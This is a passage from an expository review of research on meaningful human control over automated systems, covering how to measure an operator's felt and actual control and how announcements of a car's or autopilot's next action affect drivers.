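Rules on oversight rest on a wider idea, "meaningful human control", which holds that people should ultimately remain in control of what algorithms decide, and so morally responsible for it. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* summarises two conditions for such control that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that people can always trace the outcome of the system's operation back to human beings who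 are responsible for it.

The braking car could satisfy both. It braked because a child might be in danger, which is what its designers and presumably its driver would want, and an investigator could use its log to establish who had approved that behaviour. Yet the driver had no chance to affect the braking and may not have felt in control of it. A system could therefore be under meaningful human control in this sense while its operator has neither actual control nor a feeling of it.

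The unrequested overtaking manoeuvre is a harder case. The car responded to a reason its designers built in, which is that drivers dislike sitting behind slow lorries. But the driver may have had a reason to stay where she was, such as an upcoming exit. Whether the car met the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count, since a car can respond to the manufacturer's reasons without responding to the driver's.

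An explanation for audit mainly supports tracing, whereas one for the operator can support tracking, because a driver who learns in advance that the car will overtake can object if the system allows it. The French reviewers attribute a similar view to Robbins (2019), that meaningful human control is useful for enabling people to accept, ignore, challenge or override an algorithm's decision.

### Where the three uses overlap

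Operators sometimes have to diagnose faults, as engineers do. Suppose a car brakes hard at a bridge on an empty road, then does it again at the next bridge. Telling the driver that the car is braking for an obstacle would only repeat the system's mistake. If the display also marks where the system detected the obstacle, she can see that it is reacting to the bridge's shadow and switch the assistant off. She also needs to know if the cause is a dirty camera lens. Under Article 14, overseers are expected to detect and address anomalies and dysfunctions, which involves some diagnosis.

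The driver can stop diagnosing a problem much sooner than the engineer can. She knows enough once she can decide whether to take over, switch the assistant off or choose another road, while the engineer has to continue until they find something to change in the software.

Counterfactuals can also serve more than one of these purposes. The engineer's report on the ball included one to show how much depended on the classification. A rejected loan applicant could use one to find out whether a different nationality would have changed the result. A driver could use "if you stay in this lane, you will miss the exit" to decide whether to let the car move over.

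Some evidence suggests that counterfactuals help people predict what a system will do, which should support an operator's sense of control, according to the account of joint action in the previous section. Gyevnar and colleagues report that earlier studies found this advantage, and that people in one of them, by Celar and Byrne, also found counterfactuals more satisfying than causal explanations. The algorithm in that study only decided whether someone had drunk too much to drive legally. When Gyevnar and colleagues studied explanations of what cars did, people preferred causal explanations. But the study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict what a car would do, so the low ratings are a poor reason to withhold counterfactuals from operators.

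Le Guillou and colleagues' division between causal explanations for the public and intentions for the operator is too sharp, because a goal is itself one of the causes of an action. In Gyevnar and colleagues' study, 73% of the explanations combined at least two kinds. Even a message as short as "Braking: child may follow ball" contains an action, a trigger and an implied purpose.

What the recipient has to do next separates explanations for operators from those for debugging or audit more reliably than time pressure does. Someone who supervises a slow industrial process may have several minutes to read why the system proposes a change, and may want the causal account. An explanation can match the computation exactly and still leave a driver unable to decide whether to brake, so researchers have to test it on people who are at the controls.

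## Measuring felt control and actual control

An experiment on explanations has to measure felt and actual control separately, because an explanation can change one without the other. Researchers measure felt control by asking people about it, or by testing how long the gap between an action and its effect seems to them. To measure actual control, they have to find out what difference the operator's interventions make.

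### Rating scales

The simplest way to measure felt control is to ask participants, after each trial or block of trials, to rate how much control they felt. Researchers then average the ratings for each condition. Several questions give a more reliable score than one, provided that people answer them consistently.

The meaning of a control rating depends on how the question is worded. In *The role of intentionality, predictability and their interactions on the markers of voluntary actions*, Pech, Berry and Cleeremans had people select one of nine words on a grid, after which a tone sounded and a picture appeared. They averaged the answers to ten questions, including whether participants felt control over the selection. When participants chose the word, their ratings averaged 61 out of 100. When the researchers told them which word to select, the average was 30, barely above the 28 they gave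 when the computer made the selection. Participants pressed the key themselves in the first two cases, so a question about the key press might have produced a different pattern. A driver's rating is also ambiguous unless the question specifies whether it concerns the car's movement, the choice of manoeuvre or the result.

Good results also inflate ratings of control. Metcalfe and Greene (2007), in *Metacognition of agency*, had people play a game in which they used a mouse to slide a box along a bar, trying to touch the Xs and avoid the Os that scrolled down the screen. Players then judged how much control they had or how well they had done. In some rounds the program added random noise to the cursor ("turbulence"), and in others it counted near misses as hits ("magic"). The players noticed both kinds of interference, but their control ratings also depended on how well they had played.

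A follow-up with 43 students, which Metcalfe, Eich and Castel (2010) report in *Metacognition of agency across the lifespan*, shows the size of the problem. It added a lag between mouse and cursor, and matched the turbulence to it so that both displaced the cursor by the same amount overall. The averages for four of the six conditions were:

| Condition | Xs touched | Rated performance (0–100) | Rated control (0–100) |
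|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 81% | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| Magic | 93% | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| Lag of 250 milliseconds | 43% | 38.7 | 35.1 |
| Matched turbulence | 33% | 24.4 | 17.5 |

Magic gave the students no extra control over the cursor, and the program produced some of their hits, but their average control rating went up. Across trials, the correlation between rated control and rated performance averaged 0.87. Someone who looked only at the control ratings would wrongly conclude that magic had increased the students' actual control.

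Metcalfe and colleagues corrected for this by checking whether rated control kept pace with rated performance:

agency score = (performance − control, undistorted) − (performance − control, distorted)

For magic, this gives (73.1 − 79.5) − (85.6 − 84.4), or about −7.7 before rounding. The negative score means the students raised their performance ratings by more than their control ratings, so they recognised that they had had help, whereas children aged 8 to 10 took full credit for the assisted performance.

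The correction also showed that the students felt less out of control when the distortion followed a rule they could learn, which matters for explanations. Their score was −8.9 with the learnable lag and −13.7 with turbulence. However, the correction can hide real gains. If an explanation gave an operator more actual control and so improved her performance, both ratings might rise equally and her agency score would stay at zero.

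The bias is hard to remove through training or design because results are such a convenient clue. In a later paper also called *Metacognition of agency*, Metcalfe, Eich and Miele (2013) varied whether touched Xs exploded every time or only 75% of the time. Players took the explosions into account when judging their agency, although the explosions were unrelated to how well the mouse worked. In *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*, Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020) add that people claim agency over pleasant outcomes more readily than unpleasant ones and may give answers that make them look good. An experimenter can reduce some of these effects by asking about control before the operator learns how the manoeuvre turned out.

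### Intentional binding with a clock

Researchers turned to intentional binding partly to avoid these biases, since few participants would know which answer makes them look in control. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras introduced the original method in 2002. Participants watch a fast-moving clock hand and press a button whenever they like. A tone follows 250 milliseconds later, and they report where the hand was at either the press or the tone. In separate baseline trials, they time a press with no tone and a tone with no press, because people misjudge the time of single events too.

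The score comes from three subtractions:

press shift = judged time of press when a tone follows − judged time of press alone

tone shift = judged time of tone after a press − judged time of tone alone

binding = press shift − tone shift

Suppose a participant makes the errors below. The numbers are invented, and a minus sign means she judged the event to be earlier than it was.

| Event | Error when alone | Error when paired | Shift |
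|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −10 ms | +10 ms | +20 ms |
| Tone | +15 ms | −35 ms | −50 ms |

Her binding is 20 − (−50) = 70 milliseconds. With her baseline errors alone, the real gap of 250 milliseconds would have seemed like 275, but in the paired trials it seemed like 205.

In the 2002 experiment, participants perceived their presses and the tones as closer together in time than they were. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made their hand twitch instead, they perceived the twitch and the tone as further apart than they were. A click before the tone produced no shift in perceived timing. Haggard's team concluded that binding reflects the experience of acting voluntarily.

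The method works better in a laboratory than in a car. It requires a discrete action and a discrete effect, but steering is continuous and a lane change doesn't take effect at a single moment. A driver also can't watch a spinning clock hand and the traffic at the same time.

### Intentional binding by interval estimation

A simpler version, which Berberian and colleagues used with their autopilot, asks participants how long the gap between action and effect lasted. They may give a number, choose from a list or hold down a key for as long as they think the gap was. The researchers then compare estimates of the same real gap under two conditions:

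binding = average estimate without the participant's action − average estimate with it

If someone estimates a 400-millisecond gap as 430 milliseconds when a machine presses the button and 370 milliseconds when she presses it herself, her binding is the difference, 60 milliseconds.

People's estimates of time gaps tend to vary less than the gaps themselves. In an online experiment described below, people reproduced gaps of 600, 800 and 1,000 milliseconds as 740, 770 and 820 on average, so a difference of 400 milliseconds shrank to 80. A condition with more long gaps would therefore appear to show stronger binding, so each condition needs the same mixture of gaps.

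The binding effect may also disappear at delays that are common in real machines. Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, had people switch on a virtual light bulb, either by pressing a button or by letting an experimenter push their finger. Binding did not appear at any delay among the 35 people whose virtual hands stayed still. Among 35 others whose virtual hands moved with their own, it appeared at 200 milliseconds, was absent at 400 and had reversed by 600. Both groups still rated their agency higher at every delay when they pressed the button themselves. An experimenter who measured only binding would have wrongly concluded that people felt no agency over a light that came on half a second after they pressed the button.

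The clock method and the interval method may not measure the same thing. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, cite a finding that people's scores on the two are uncorrelated. Saad, Musolino and Hemmer, in *Intentional binding*, suggest that a sense of agency is so basic to human experience that a valid measure of it should show binding in every healthy person, not just on average.

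### Agency or only causation?

Hoerl and colleagues raise a more basic objection. People know that pressing a button can make something happen a moment later, as at a pedestrian crossing, but they have no reason to think that a twitch of the hand causes a tone. Participants in the 2002 experiment may therefore have bound the press to the tone because they believed the press caused it. Binding might depend only on whether a movement caused a later event, and not on whether the movement was voluntary.

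Several findings fit this view. People show binding, though less of it, when a machine pushes the button down. They show little or none when they cause a tone themselves but believe that someone else did.

The most direct evidence comes from *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019), a virtual-reality experiment in which participants pressed a virtual button, watched a recording of their own virtual hand pressing it, or saw it go down by itself. Intentional binding was equally strong for the real press and the recorded one, although participants reported more agency over the real press. A NeuroBanter blog post from the research team, *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), proposes that people perceive any events as closer together in time and space when they infer a common cause.

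Researchers could try to isolate the effect of intention by subtracting the binding that people show when they merely watch a cause and its effect. Hoerl and colleagues doubt that this is enough. People have better grounds for inferring a cause when they intervene than when they watch, so stronger causal belief could also explain the remaining binding.

Another reply is that the result may not hold up. Wiesing and Zimmermann ran three versions of the virtual-reality experiment with 26 people each. Participants judged the gap to be shorter after their own press than after the recorded one in all three versions (271 milliseconds against 335 in the first, 315 against 351 in the second, and 378 against 410 in the third). Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention drives binding, but they could not establish why their results differed from Suzuki's. They had suspected that bunched estimates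 hid the effect in the original, but their own test did not confirm this. They tentatively suggest that the equipment that tracked participants' hands made the difference. Someone who presses a button also knows more exactly when it will go down than someone who watches, which might shorten the gap even if intention plays no part. In the same year, *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion.

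This dispute affects what we can conclude from the experiments on automation. People estimated longer delays when the autopilot was more automated. They may have felt less agency, or they may only have thought that their last key press did less to cause the manoeuvre. Their ratings also fell, which makes the first explanation more credible in that case.

Binding is a riskier measure in experiments on explanations, because explanations make events more predictable. In Pech and colleagues' experiment, participants estimated the gap at 373 milliseconds when the picture always matched the selected word and at 407 when it rarely did, averaged over who made the selection. When the computer made the selection, predictability had no detectable effect on ratings of control. A message that only told an operator what to expect could therefore strengthen binding without making her feel more in control.

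### When ratings and binding disagree

Hoerl and colleagues cite six studies in which ratings and binding were correlated and five in which they diverged. They also diverge when people instruct a computer to act for them. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) is a particularly awkward case for research on AI because the same change lowered ratings and raised binding.

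Participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if the circle turned red before it stopped. In some blocks they worked alone. In others, an artificial partner called Bobby, shown as a smiling face, could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that did this on 30% of trials, and only when the circle was close to its maximum size. After each trial, participants reproduced the length of time between the tone that sounded when the circle stopped and a change in the circle's colour. They then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

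The researchers analysed only trials where the participant stopped the circle. They divided the reproduced gap by the real one, so a lower ratio means stronger binding.

| Condition | Control rating, first experiment (123 people) | Gap ratio, first experiment | Control rating, second experiment (102 people) | Gap ratio, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 0.98 | 71.6 | 0.89 |
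| Bobby watching | – | – | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 0.91 | 62.0 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control when they had a partner who could act, but they showed more binding. Le and colleagues attribute the lower control ratings to divided responsibility, since people feel less responsible for an outcome when someone else could have acted. They attribute the increased binding to choice, because participants working alone had to press the key to avoid the worst result, while those with a partner could have left it to the partner, which made pressing more of a decision.

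The evidence for the lower ratings is much stronger than for the increased binding. Le and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are if a difference exists than if it does not. For ratings, the factor was 7.5 in the first experiment and above 1,000 for both together. For binding, it was 2.3 and then 3, and 3 is about the lowest value researchers usually count as support. In the second experiment, binding did not differ reliably between an active Bobby and a Bobby who only watched.

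Even so, a designer who tested this partner with only one of the measures would get the wrong impression, and a different one depending on the measure. The question for an operator is whether she feels in command, and ratings are arguably the better measure of that, despite their biases. Binding is useful as additional evidence when the two agree.

### The difference an intervention makes

Neither measure reveals whether the operator could have changed anything. For that, researchers have to compare what happened when she intervened with what the system would have done without her:

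actual control = outcome with the operator's intervention − outcome without it

Measuring an operator's actual control requires a score for how closely the outcome matches what she intended. A driving simulator can then replay the same traffic with her steering connected and disconnected to compare the scores. Suppose a driver wants to stay in her lane to reach an exit, but the car keeps trying to overtake. She makes the exit in 40 of 50 runs (0.8) with her steering connected, and the car happens to make it in 15 of 50 (0.3) with her steering disconnected. Her interventions therefore raise the score by 0.5. The difference would be zero if the car ignored her steering, and it could be negative if she overcorrected and caused crashes.

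Actual control is different from performance. In the game with Xs and Os, magic raised the proportion of hits from 81% to 93%, while the player's influence on the cursor stayed the same. Likewise, an assisted driver can arrive safely every time without affecting the journey.

The calculation needs care in two situations. When the system already does what the operator wants, she has no reason to intervene, and the difference is zero even if her controls work perfectly. Experimenters therefore have to include trials in which they give her a goal that differs from the system's. The difference is also zero when a backup would have produced the same result, for example if automatic braking would have stopped the car at the same spot if she had not braked.

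Bobby was a partial backup of this kind. Le and colleagues stress that participants could press the key at will in every condition. But a participant working alone who failed to press always lost the maximum, whereas Bobby would sometimes have prevented that loss. On average, pressing the key made less difference when Bobby could act, so the participants who reported less control over the outcome may have been partly right.

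### Intervening at the right moments

An operator with working controls still has to know when to use them. Signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people distinguish two kinds of event, provides a score for this. A hit is an intervention when the system is wrong, and a false alarm is an intervention when it is right. The operator's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

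d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1.

Imagine two operators who each supervise 100 actions, of which 20 are wrong:

| Operator | Intervenes when system is wrong | Intervenes when system is right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
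| Selective | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 |
| Jumpy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 |

The jumpy operator catches more errors, but only because she interrupts most of what the system does. An experimenter who counted only the errors caught would favour a display that made operators nervous, and one who counted only unnecessary interventions would favour a display that made them complacent. The share of wrong actions that an operator lets through, 20% for the selective operator and 10% for the jumpy one, directly measures overreliance and should be reported with d′.

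Sensitivity is difficult to measure when failures are rare, as they should be in a car or an aircraft. With 20 wrong actions, catching one more changes the hit rate by five percentage points. If the operator catches all 20, the z-score of the hit rate is infinite, and researchers have to adjust the rate slightly, for instance by adding half a trial to each count. Researchers can get better statistics by making the system fail more often in the laboratory, but this also makes participants more suspicious.

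Researchers must also score the operator's own decisions and exclude the effect of any help she receives. Metcalfe and colleagues calculated d′ for touching Xs rather than Os. It rose from 2.92 to 3.73 in the "magic" condition, where the game helped the players, although they had become no better at telling the letters apart. Sensitivity is also only part of actual control, because an operator may spot every error and still have an override button that does nothing.

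### Takeovers and shares of the work

When a system hands over control, or an operator takes it, researchers usually time how long she takes to act. In a car, they might measure the seconds from a warning to the first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. Reaction time alone is a poor guide, because a startled driver can swerve quickly into another lane. Measures of takeover quality therefore also include how far the car strays from its lane, how abruptly it brakes and how close it comes to a collision. A common measure of the safety margin is the time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A gap of 20 metres closing at 5 metres per second leaves four seconds.

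Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so an average that leaves them out makes the group look faster than it was. Unprompted takeovers also test whether the operator notices for herself that she is needed, whereas an alarm tells her. An explanation of the system's plans could help most when there is no alarm.

The operator's share of the contribution is easier to record. In the shared-joystick experiment by Collier and colleagues, it was 1 − α, the weight that the software gave to the operator's command. For an AI agent, it could be the proportion of steps that the user chose or edited. But this share doesn't measure how much the operator affected the outcome. A user who rejects one disastrous step out of a hundred has made 1% of the decisions but may have saved the project. A high share can also be a sign of trouble, as when a driver constantly fights the steering. The share is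 most useful as a description of how the work was divided, read together with the effect of the operator's interventions.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between felt and actual control from one trial to the next. A well-calibrated operator feels in control when she is and notices when she isn't. Calibration matters most on trials where she has little control, because she may need to slow down, call for help or switch the system off early.

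Researchers can calculate the correlation between felt and actual control across one person's trials. Metcalfe and colleagues did this for performance, and the students' ratings of how well they had played correlated with their actual hits at 0.89 on average. Yet the students consistently underrated themselves. With an undistorted mouse, they touched 81% of the Xs but rated their performance 73 out of 100. A correlation shows whether felt control rises and falls with actual control, but not whether it is too high or too low overall, so researchers also need to compare the averages.

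In this invented example, a driver completes the same six trials with each of three versions of a lane-changing assistant. The assistant yields to her steering to a different degree in each trial, and a simulator measures her actual control as the percentage of her intended change that her steering could produce. The first version shows no message, the second displays "You are in control" whenever it changes lanes, and the third shows how far and for how long she can still alter the manoeuvre. For simplicity, the messages affect only how much control she feels, which she rates from 0 to 100.

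| Trial | Actual control | Felt control, no message | Felt control, "You are in control" | Felt control, remaining options shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 65 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 65 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 85 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 30 | 55 | 50 |
| 5 | 80 | 50 | 75 | 70 |
| 6 | 90 | 50 | 75 | 70 |
| Average | 50 | 45 | 70 | 45 |
| Correlation with actual control | | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

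The reassuring message raises every rating of felt control by 25 points. The average rises from 45 to 70, so the message does best on the usual test, but the driver is no better at telling when she has control. In the first two trials, where her steering does almost nothing, she now feels more in control than she did in any trial without a message.

The display of remaining options lowers felt control in the first three trials and raises it in the last three, as an accurate display should. Average felt control stays at 45, but its correlation with actual control rises from 0.24 to 0.99. An experiment that compared only average ratings would find no effect.

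Real ratings would be much noisier, and a researcher would need far more than six trials per person. Actual control also has to vary between trials, or the researcher can't test whether the ratings change with it. Ratings can be accurate even when the driver has no control. If the assistant ignored her in every trial and she rated her control at zero each time, her ratings would be exactly right. Calibration therefore supplements the measures of actual control but can't replace them.

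### Trust and acceptability

Studies of explanations often measure whether operators trust the system or find it acceptable, rather than measuring control. Trust is roughly a person's willingness to rely on the system, and acceptability is her willingness to use it and let it act. Both are attitudes to the system, whereas control concerns the operator's own part in what happens. People trust lifts and airline pilots but have almost no control over them. A driver may have full control of a car whose assistant she distrusts, and her distrust may be why she keeps her hands on the wheel.

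Felt control and actual control can move in opposite directions. If a persuasive message led an operator to accept more of a system's actions, including the wrong ones, her trust and acceptability scores would probably rise while her hit rate fell. She might also report feeling more in control, because things had mostly gone well.

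## Announcing what the system is about to do

The simplest explanation a system can give its operator is a message about its next action, such as "Changing lanes". This message leaves out why the system chose the action and how likely the action is to be right. It might still help the operator feel in control, since people in Wegner's experiments felt more control over someone else's arms when a voice correctly described the movements in advance.

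### What a few seconds' notice allows

Suppose five seconds before the car overtakes the lorry, a voice announces, "Overtaking. Brake to stay." The driver expects the car to indicate, leave its lane and speed up. When it does, she can match what she sees and feels to what she expected. If she likes the idea of overtaking, she may also adopt the plan, and then the car's movement matches her intention too.

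Wen and colleagues describe an experiment which suggests that predictability alone can strengthen the sense of agency. Participants used joysticks and worked with a partner to keep a cursor on a moving target. Sharing the task lowered their sense of agency, but predictable effects from a cooperative partner raised it, even when the cursor's movements were unrelated to the participant's own joystick movements.

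The notice also gives the driver time to prepare an objection. Without it, she has to work out what the car is doing, decide whether she minds and find the brake, all while the car is crossing the line. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which drivers took longer to brake in an emergency when they were using cruise control than when they controlled the speed themselves, probably in part because they had not prepared to move. Whether an announcement leaves her enough time depends on a simple sum:

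time to spare = notice given − time to take in the message − time to decide − time to act

If an operator needs two seconds to hear the message, one and a half to decide and half a second to press the brake, five seconds' notice leaves her one second to spare. With one second's notice, she would brake three seconds too late. The announcement could still make her feel more in control, because she needs less time to expect the system's movement than to prevent it.

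An announcement could also weaken the feeling of control. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people feel they willed an event when they have a relevant thought just before it, the thought matches the event, and nothing else is an obvious cause. An announcement can supply a matching thought, but it also draws attention to the car as the cause, especially if it is worded "I am overtaking". We therefore can't tell from theory whether announcements help.

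### Previewing an autopilot's next move

Bruno Berberian had found that people felt less agency as an autopilot took over more of the work, and he later helped test a remedy. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, ran two experiments in which people supervised an aircraft and received messages about what the system was about to do. The team expected the messages to increase control, performance and acceptance of the system.

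Le Goff and colleagues report that the messages improved performance and acceptance of the system, and conclude that the same principles could help supervisors keep a strong sense of control. However, their abstract does not list a greater sense of control among the benefits, so the experiments are better evidence that announcements make a system acceptable than that they make operators feel in control.

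*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* goes further, citing the experiments as showing that a weaker sense of agency directly reduces acceptance. It proposes that explanations make a system more acceptable by strengthening the operator's sense of agency. But the researchers varied the messages, and a message can make a system more acceptable without affecting the sense of agency, since people may like being kept informed. To test the proposal, researchers would have to check whether acceptance rises only when the sense of agency does, or change the sense of agency in some other way and see whether acceptance also changes.

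The improvement in performance also makes ratings of control harder to interpret, because good results inflate them. If a message helps a supervisor perform better, a higher rating may reflect the good result more than the preview.

### When the driver wanted something else

Announcements should matter most when the operator had a different plan. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which one person in each pair decided what to do and the other followed. When the two shared an intention, both felt a strong sense of agency. When their intentions conflicted, the decider still felt a strong sense of agency but the follower felt a weak one, and a driver is in the follower's position when her car overrules her.

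Wen's group at the University of Tokyo staged this conflict in a driving simulator for *The Influence of Sharing Intentions of Driving Assistance System* (Okitsu, Wen and colleagues). The 44 participants had held a driving licence for 2.3 years on average. The system drove behind other cars until one of them suddenly slowed. The researchers had told participants beforehand whether to brake or steer, and the system always did the other, changing lanes if the driver braked and braking if she steered. Her inputs had no effect on the car during the manoeuvre. The system then returned control to her with a signal on the screen, and for about ten seconds she had to keep her distance from the car ahead as constant as possible.

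Each participant drove twice, once in each scenario. On one drive, a voice announced the system's intention, such as "Braking hard" or "Changing lanes", as the manoeuvre began. The other drive had no voice. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their sense of agency over the car, their trust in the system and their own driving.

All three ratings were significantly higher with the voice. Participants also kept a steadier distance once they were driving themselves. Okitsu and colleagues propose that the voice preserved drivers' sense of agency by helping them understand the system and go along with it, and that drivers who kept a sense of agency responded faster when they got control back.

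The steering data suggest a simpler explanation for the better driving. Although the wheel was disconnected, the simulator recorded how far the driver turned it and compared this with the system's own steering. The voice made the difference larger in the first second of the manoeuvre, perhaps because it startled participants, who had not been told to expect it. In the last second before the handover, the voice made the difference smaller. Okitsu and colleagues note that the car lurches if a driver takes over with the wheel turned far to one side, and they use this to explain why one scenario was harder than the other. It could also explain much of the benefit of the voice, because drivers who had understood the manoeuvre held the wheel in a better position when it was reconnected, regardless of how much agency they felt.

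The experiment also compared a voice with silence, so any timely sound might have had some of the same effect. A control group that heard an uninformative phrase would have helped rule this out.

The voice announcement increased drivers' sense of agency over the car, although they had no actual control during the manoeuvre with or without it. It also led them to steer more as the system did, which was useful here because the system avoided the collision every time. If drivers followed the system just as readily when it was wrong, understanding what it was about to do would leave them worse off.

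### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

An announcement can describe the action or the situation that prompted it. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared the two with 64 students at Stanford University. The students drove a 12-kilometre simulated course, and the car took over only to brake when a collision was imminent, for example when a pedestrian stepped into the road. The alert and the braking were about one second apart. One group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers called a "how" message, another heard "Obstacle ahead", a "why" message, a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard nothing.

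Students who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so least often, 1.06 times on average. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" implied the car had taken responsibility, and that the students therefore became passive and neglected the steering, which was still their job. This fits the worry that an announcement can make the car seem like the cause of the action. But the researchers did not ask the students how much control they felt, so this is a guess about their state of mind.

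The result also needs some caution because the researchers analysed six measures of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only on this one. With that many measures, one is fairly likely to look significant by chance. "Obstacle ahead" helped only when the car also announced the braking. On its own it made no difference compared with silence, although the researchers write in the abstract that "why" messages improved driving.

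The students did accept the car more readily when it gave a reason. They rated it on adjectives such as "helpful" and "reliable", and their total scores averaged 24.3 if they heard a reason and 21.4 if they did not. Koo and colleagues also report that the combined message made students feel worst, which they attribute to information overload. The figures for this are hard to interpret, because Koo and colleagues state that a higher score means better feelings, yet the group they describe as feeling least positive has the higher average.

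Systems that give reasons should still announce an action when the operator cannot guess it, as when a car might go around an obstacle or stop behind it. The students could guess the action because the researchers had told them that every alert signalled an automatic one. A student who heard "Obstacle ahead" could therefore infer that the car was about to brake, and she also learned where to look. From "Car is braking" she learned something she was about to feel in the pedal anyway. Systems can also combine a goal with the next step in one message.

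A later study by Koo's group, from 2016, did measure felt control. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) reports its finding that an alert giving the reason before the car acted increased drivers' sense of control and alertness and reduced their anxiety. This is the most direct evidence that advance notice helps a driver feel in control. The drivers were again doing much of the driving while the car intervened to prevent collisions, so the result may not extend to someone who only supervises.

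### Before the act, after it, or by permission

Previous studies had varied both the content and the timing of messages, so it was hard to tell which mattered. Du and colleagues therefore kept the wording as similar as possible and varied the timing. In a high-fidelity simulator at the University of Michigan, 32 people each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a fully self-driving car. On each drive, the car reacted to three unexpected events, such as an approaching police car or a blocked road.

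| Drive | Timing of the message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – |
| Before | 7 seconds before the car acted | "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." |
| After | Within 1 second after the car acted | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Permission | An explanation, then a question 7 seconds later | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" |

On the permission drive, participants approved or rejected the action aloud, and the car did not act if they rejected it. After each drive, they rated their trust in the car, how much they liked it, their anxiety and their mental workload.

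Participants trusted the car significantly more when it explained its actions beforehand than on any of the other three drives. They also preferred this car to the silent one and to the one that asked permission. But when Du and colleagues averaged the drives with explanations before and after an action, trust was no higher than with no explanation. These results fit earlier studies that Du and colleagues review. In one, drivers trusted a car more when it described an action in advance. In another, explanations given after the car had asked the driver to take over improved drivers' perceived understanding but not their trust.

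That second study shows that a late explanation can still be useful. Someone who learns why the car changed lanes may be better at predicting what it will do next time. Du's participants had little chance to benefit from this, because each event was different and each drive was short.

Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the drives. Anxiety averaged only 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the messages had little room to reduce it. Some of the difference in trust could be due to what happened on the road, because each type of message came with its own three events. The drive with late explanations, for example, included a truck that had stopped abruptly.

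The permission drive is the most relevant to actual control because only on that drive could participants prevent an action. Yet they did not trust this car more than the silent one in ratings of qualities such as competence and dependability. They also judged it less intelligent than the car that announced its actions and went ahead. Du and colleagues suggest that participants thought a car that had to ask was less capable, or found it a burden to keep making decisions. When participants ranked the four drives by trust, however, the permission drive did about as well as the drive with advance explanations, and both ranked above the drive with late explanations.

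Du and colleagues did not measure felt control, so their results don't show that people felt less in control when the car asked permission. A car could also let a driver object by announcing a manoeuvre and carrying it out unless she intervenes. She would then have to act only when she disagreed, which should be less tiring than answering a question every time. Du's car with advance explanations worked almost this way, but the researchers had told participants not to take over.

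### Movement that gives away the goal

A robot can announce its goal through the way it moves. When someone reaches across a table towards two cups, an onlooker can often tell which cup they want before the hand arrives. In 2013, the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa developed a method for planning robot movements that reveal their goal early in the same way. They called a movement legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal from the first part of it.

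Their model assumes that people expect a robot to be fairly efficient. The observer considers each possible goal and judges how wasteful the movement so far would be if that were the real one:

extra cost for goal G = cost of path so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from start to G

The less wasteful the path would be for a goal, the more likely that goal is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−extra cost for goal G)

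Here P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the robot moved, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by the total for all the goals turns the results into probabilities.

A robot arm is about to reach for one of two cups. The cups are 40 centimetres in front of it, one 10 centimetres to the left of centre and the other 10 centimetres to the right. The arm's target is the right-hand cup. At the start, the observer thinks both cups are equally likely to be the target. Each centimetre of travel counts as one unit of cost. The table compares two paths when the hand has moved 10 centimetres forward.

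| Path | Position of hand | Extra cost if goal is right cup | Extra cost if goal is left cup | Probability of right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cup | 2.5 cm right of centre | 0 | 1.58 | 83% |
| Exaggerated | 6 cm right of centre | 0.70 | 4.43 | 98% |

The exaggerated path is slightly longer, but it would be a very odd way to reach for the left-hand cup, so the observer can rule that cup out sooner. To score a whole movement that lasts for a time T, Dragan and colleagues average the probability of the true goal over time and give early moments more weight:

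legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

A planner can then look for the path with the highest score, within a limit on how inefficient the movement may become.

Legible movement differs from predictable movement, which is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. Someone who knows that the arm is reaching for the right-hand cup expects it to go straight there, and may find the exaggerated path strange. A spoken announcement and a legible movement can therefore conflict. After announcing a lane change, a car should probably make an ordinary one, but without an announcement it might do better to drift towards the lane marking first.

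Unlike speech, the method lets the operator see the intention while she watches the road, without waiting for the end of a sentence. However, the formula describes how well someone can guess a goal and does not measure how much control she feels. It also requires her to know roughly what the possible goals are, and it doesn't work for software with no visible movement.

### Notice without a way to object

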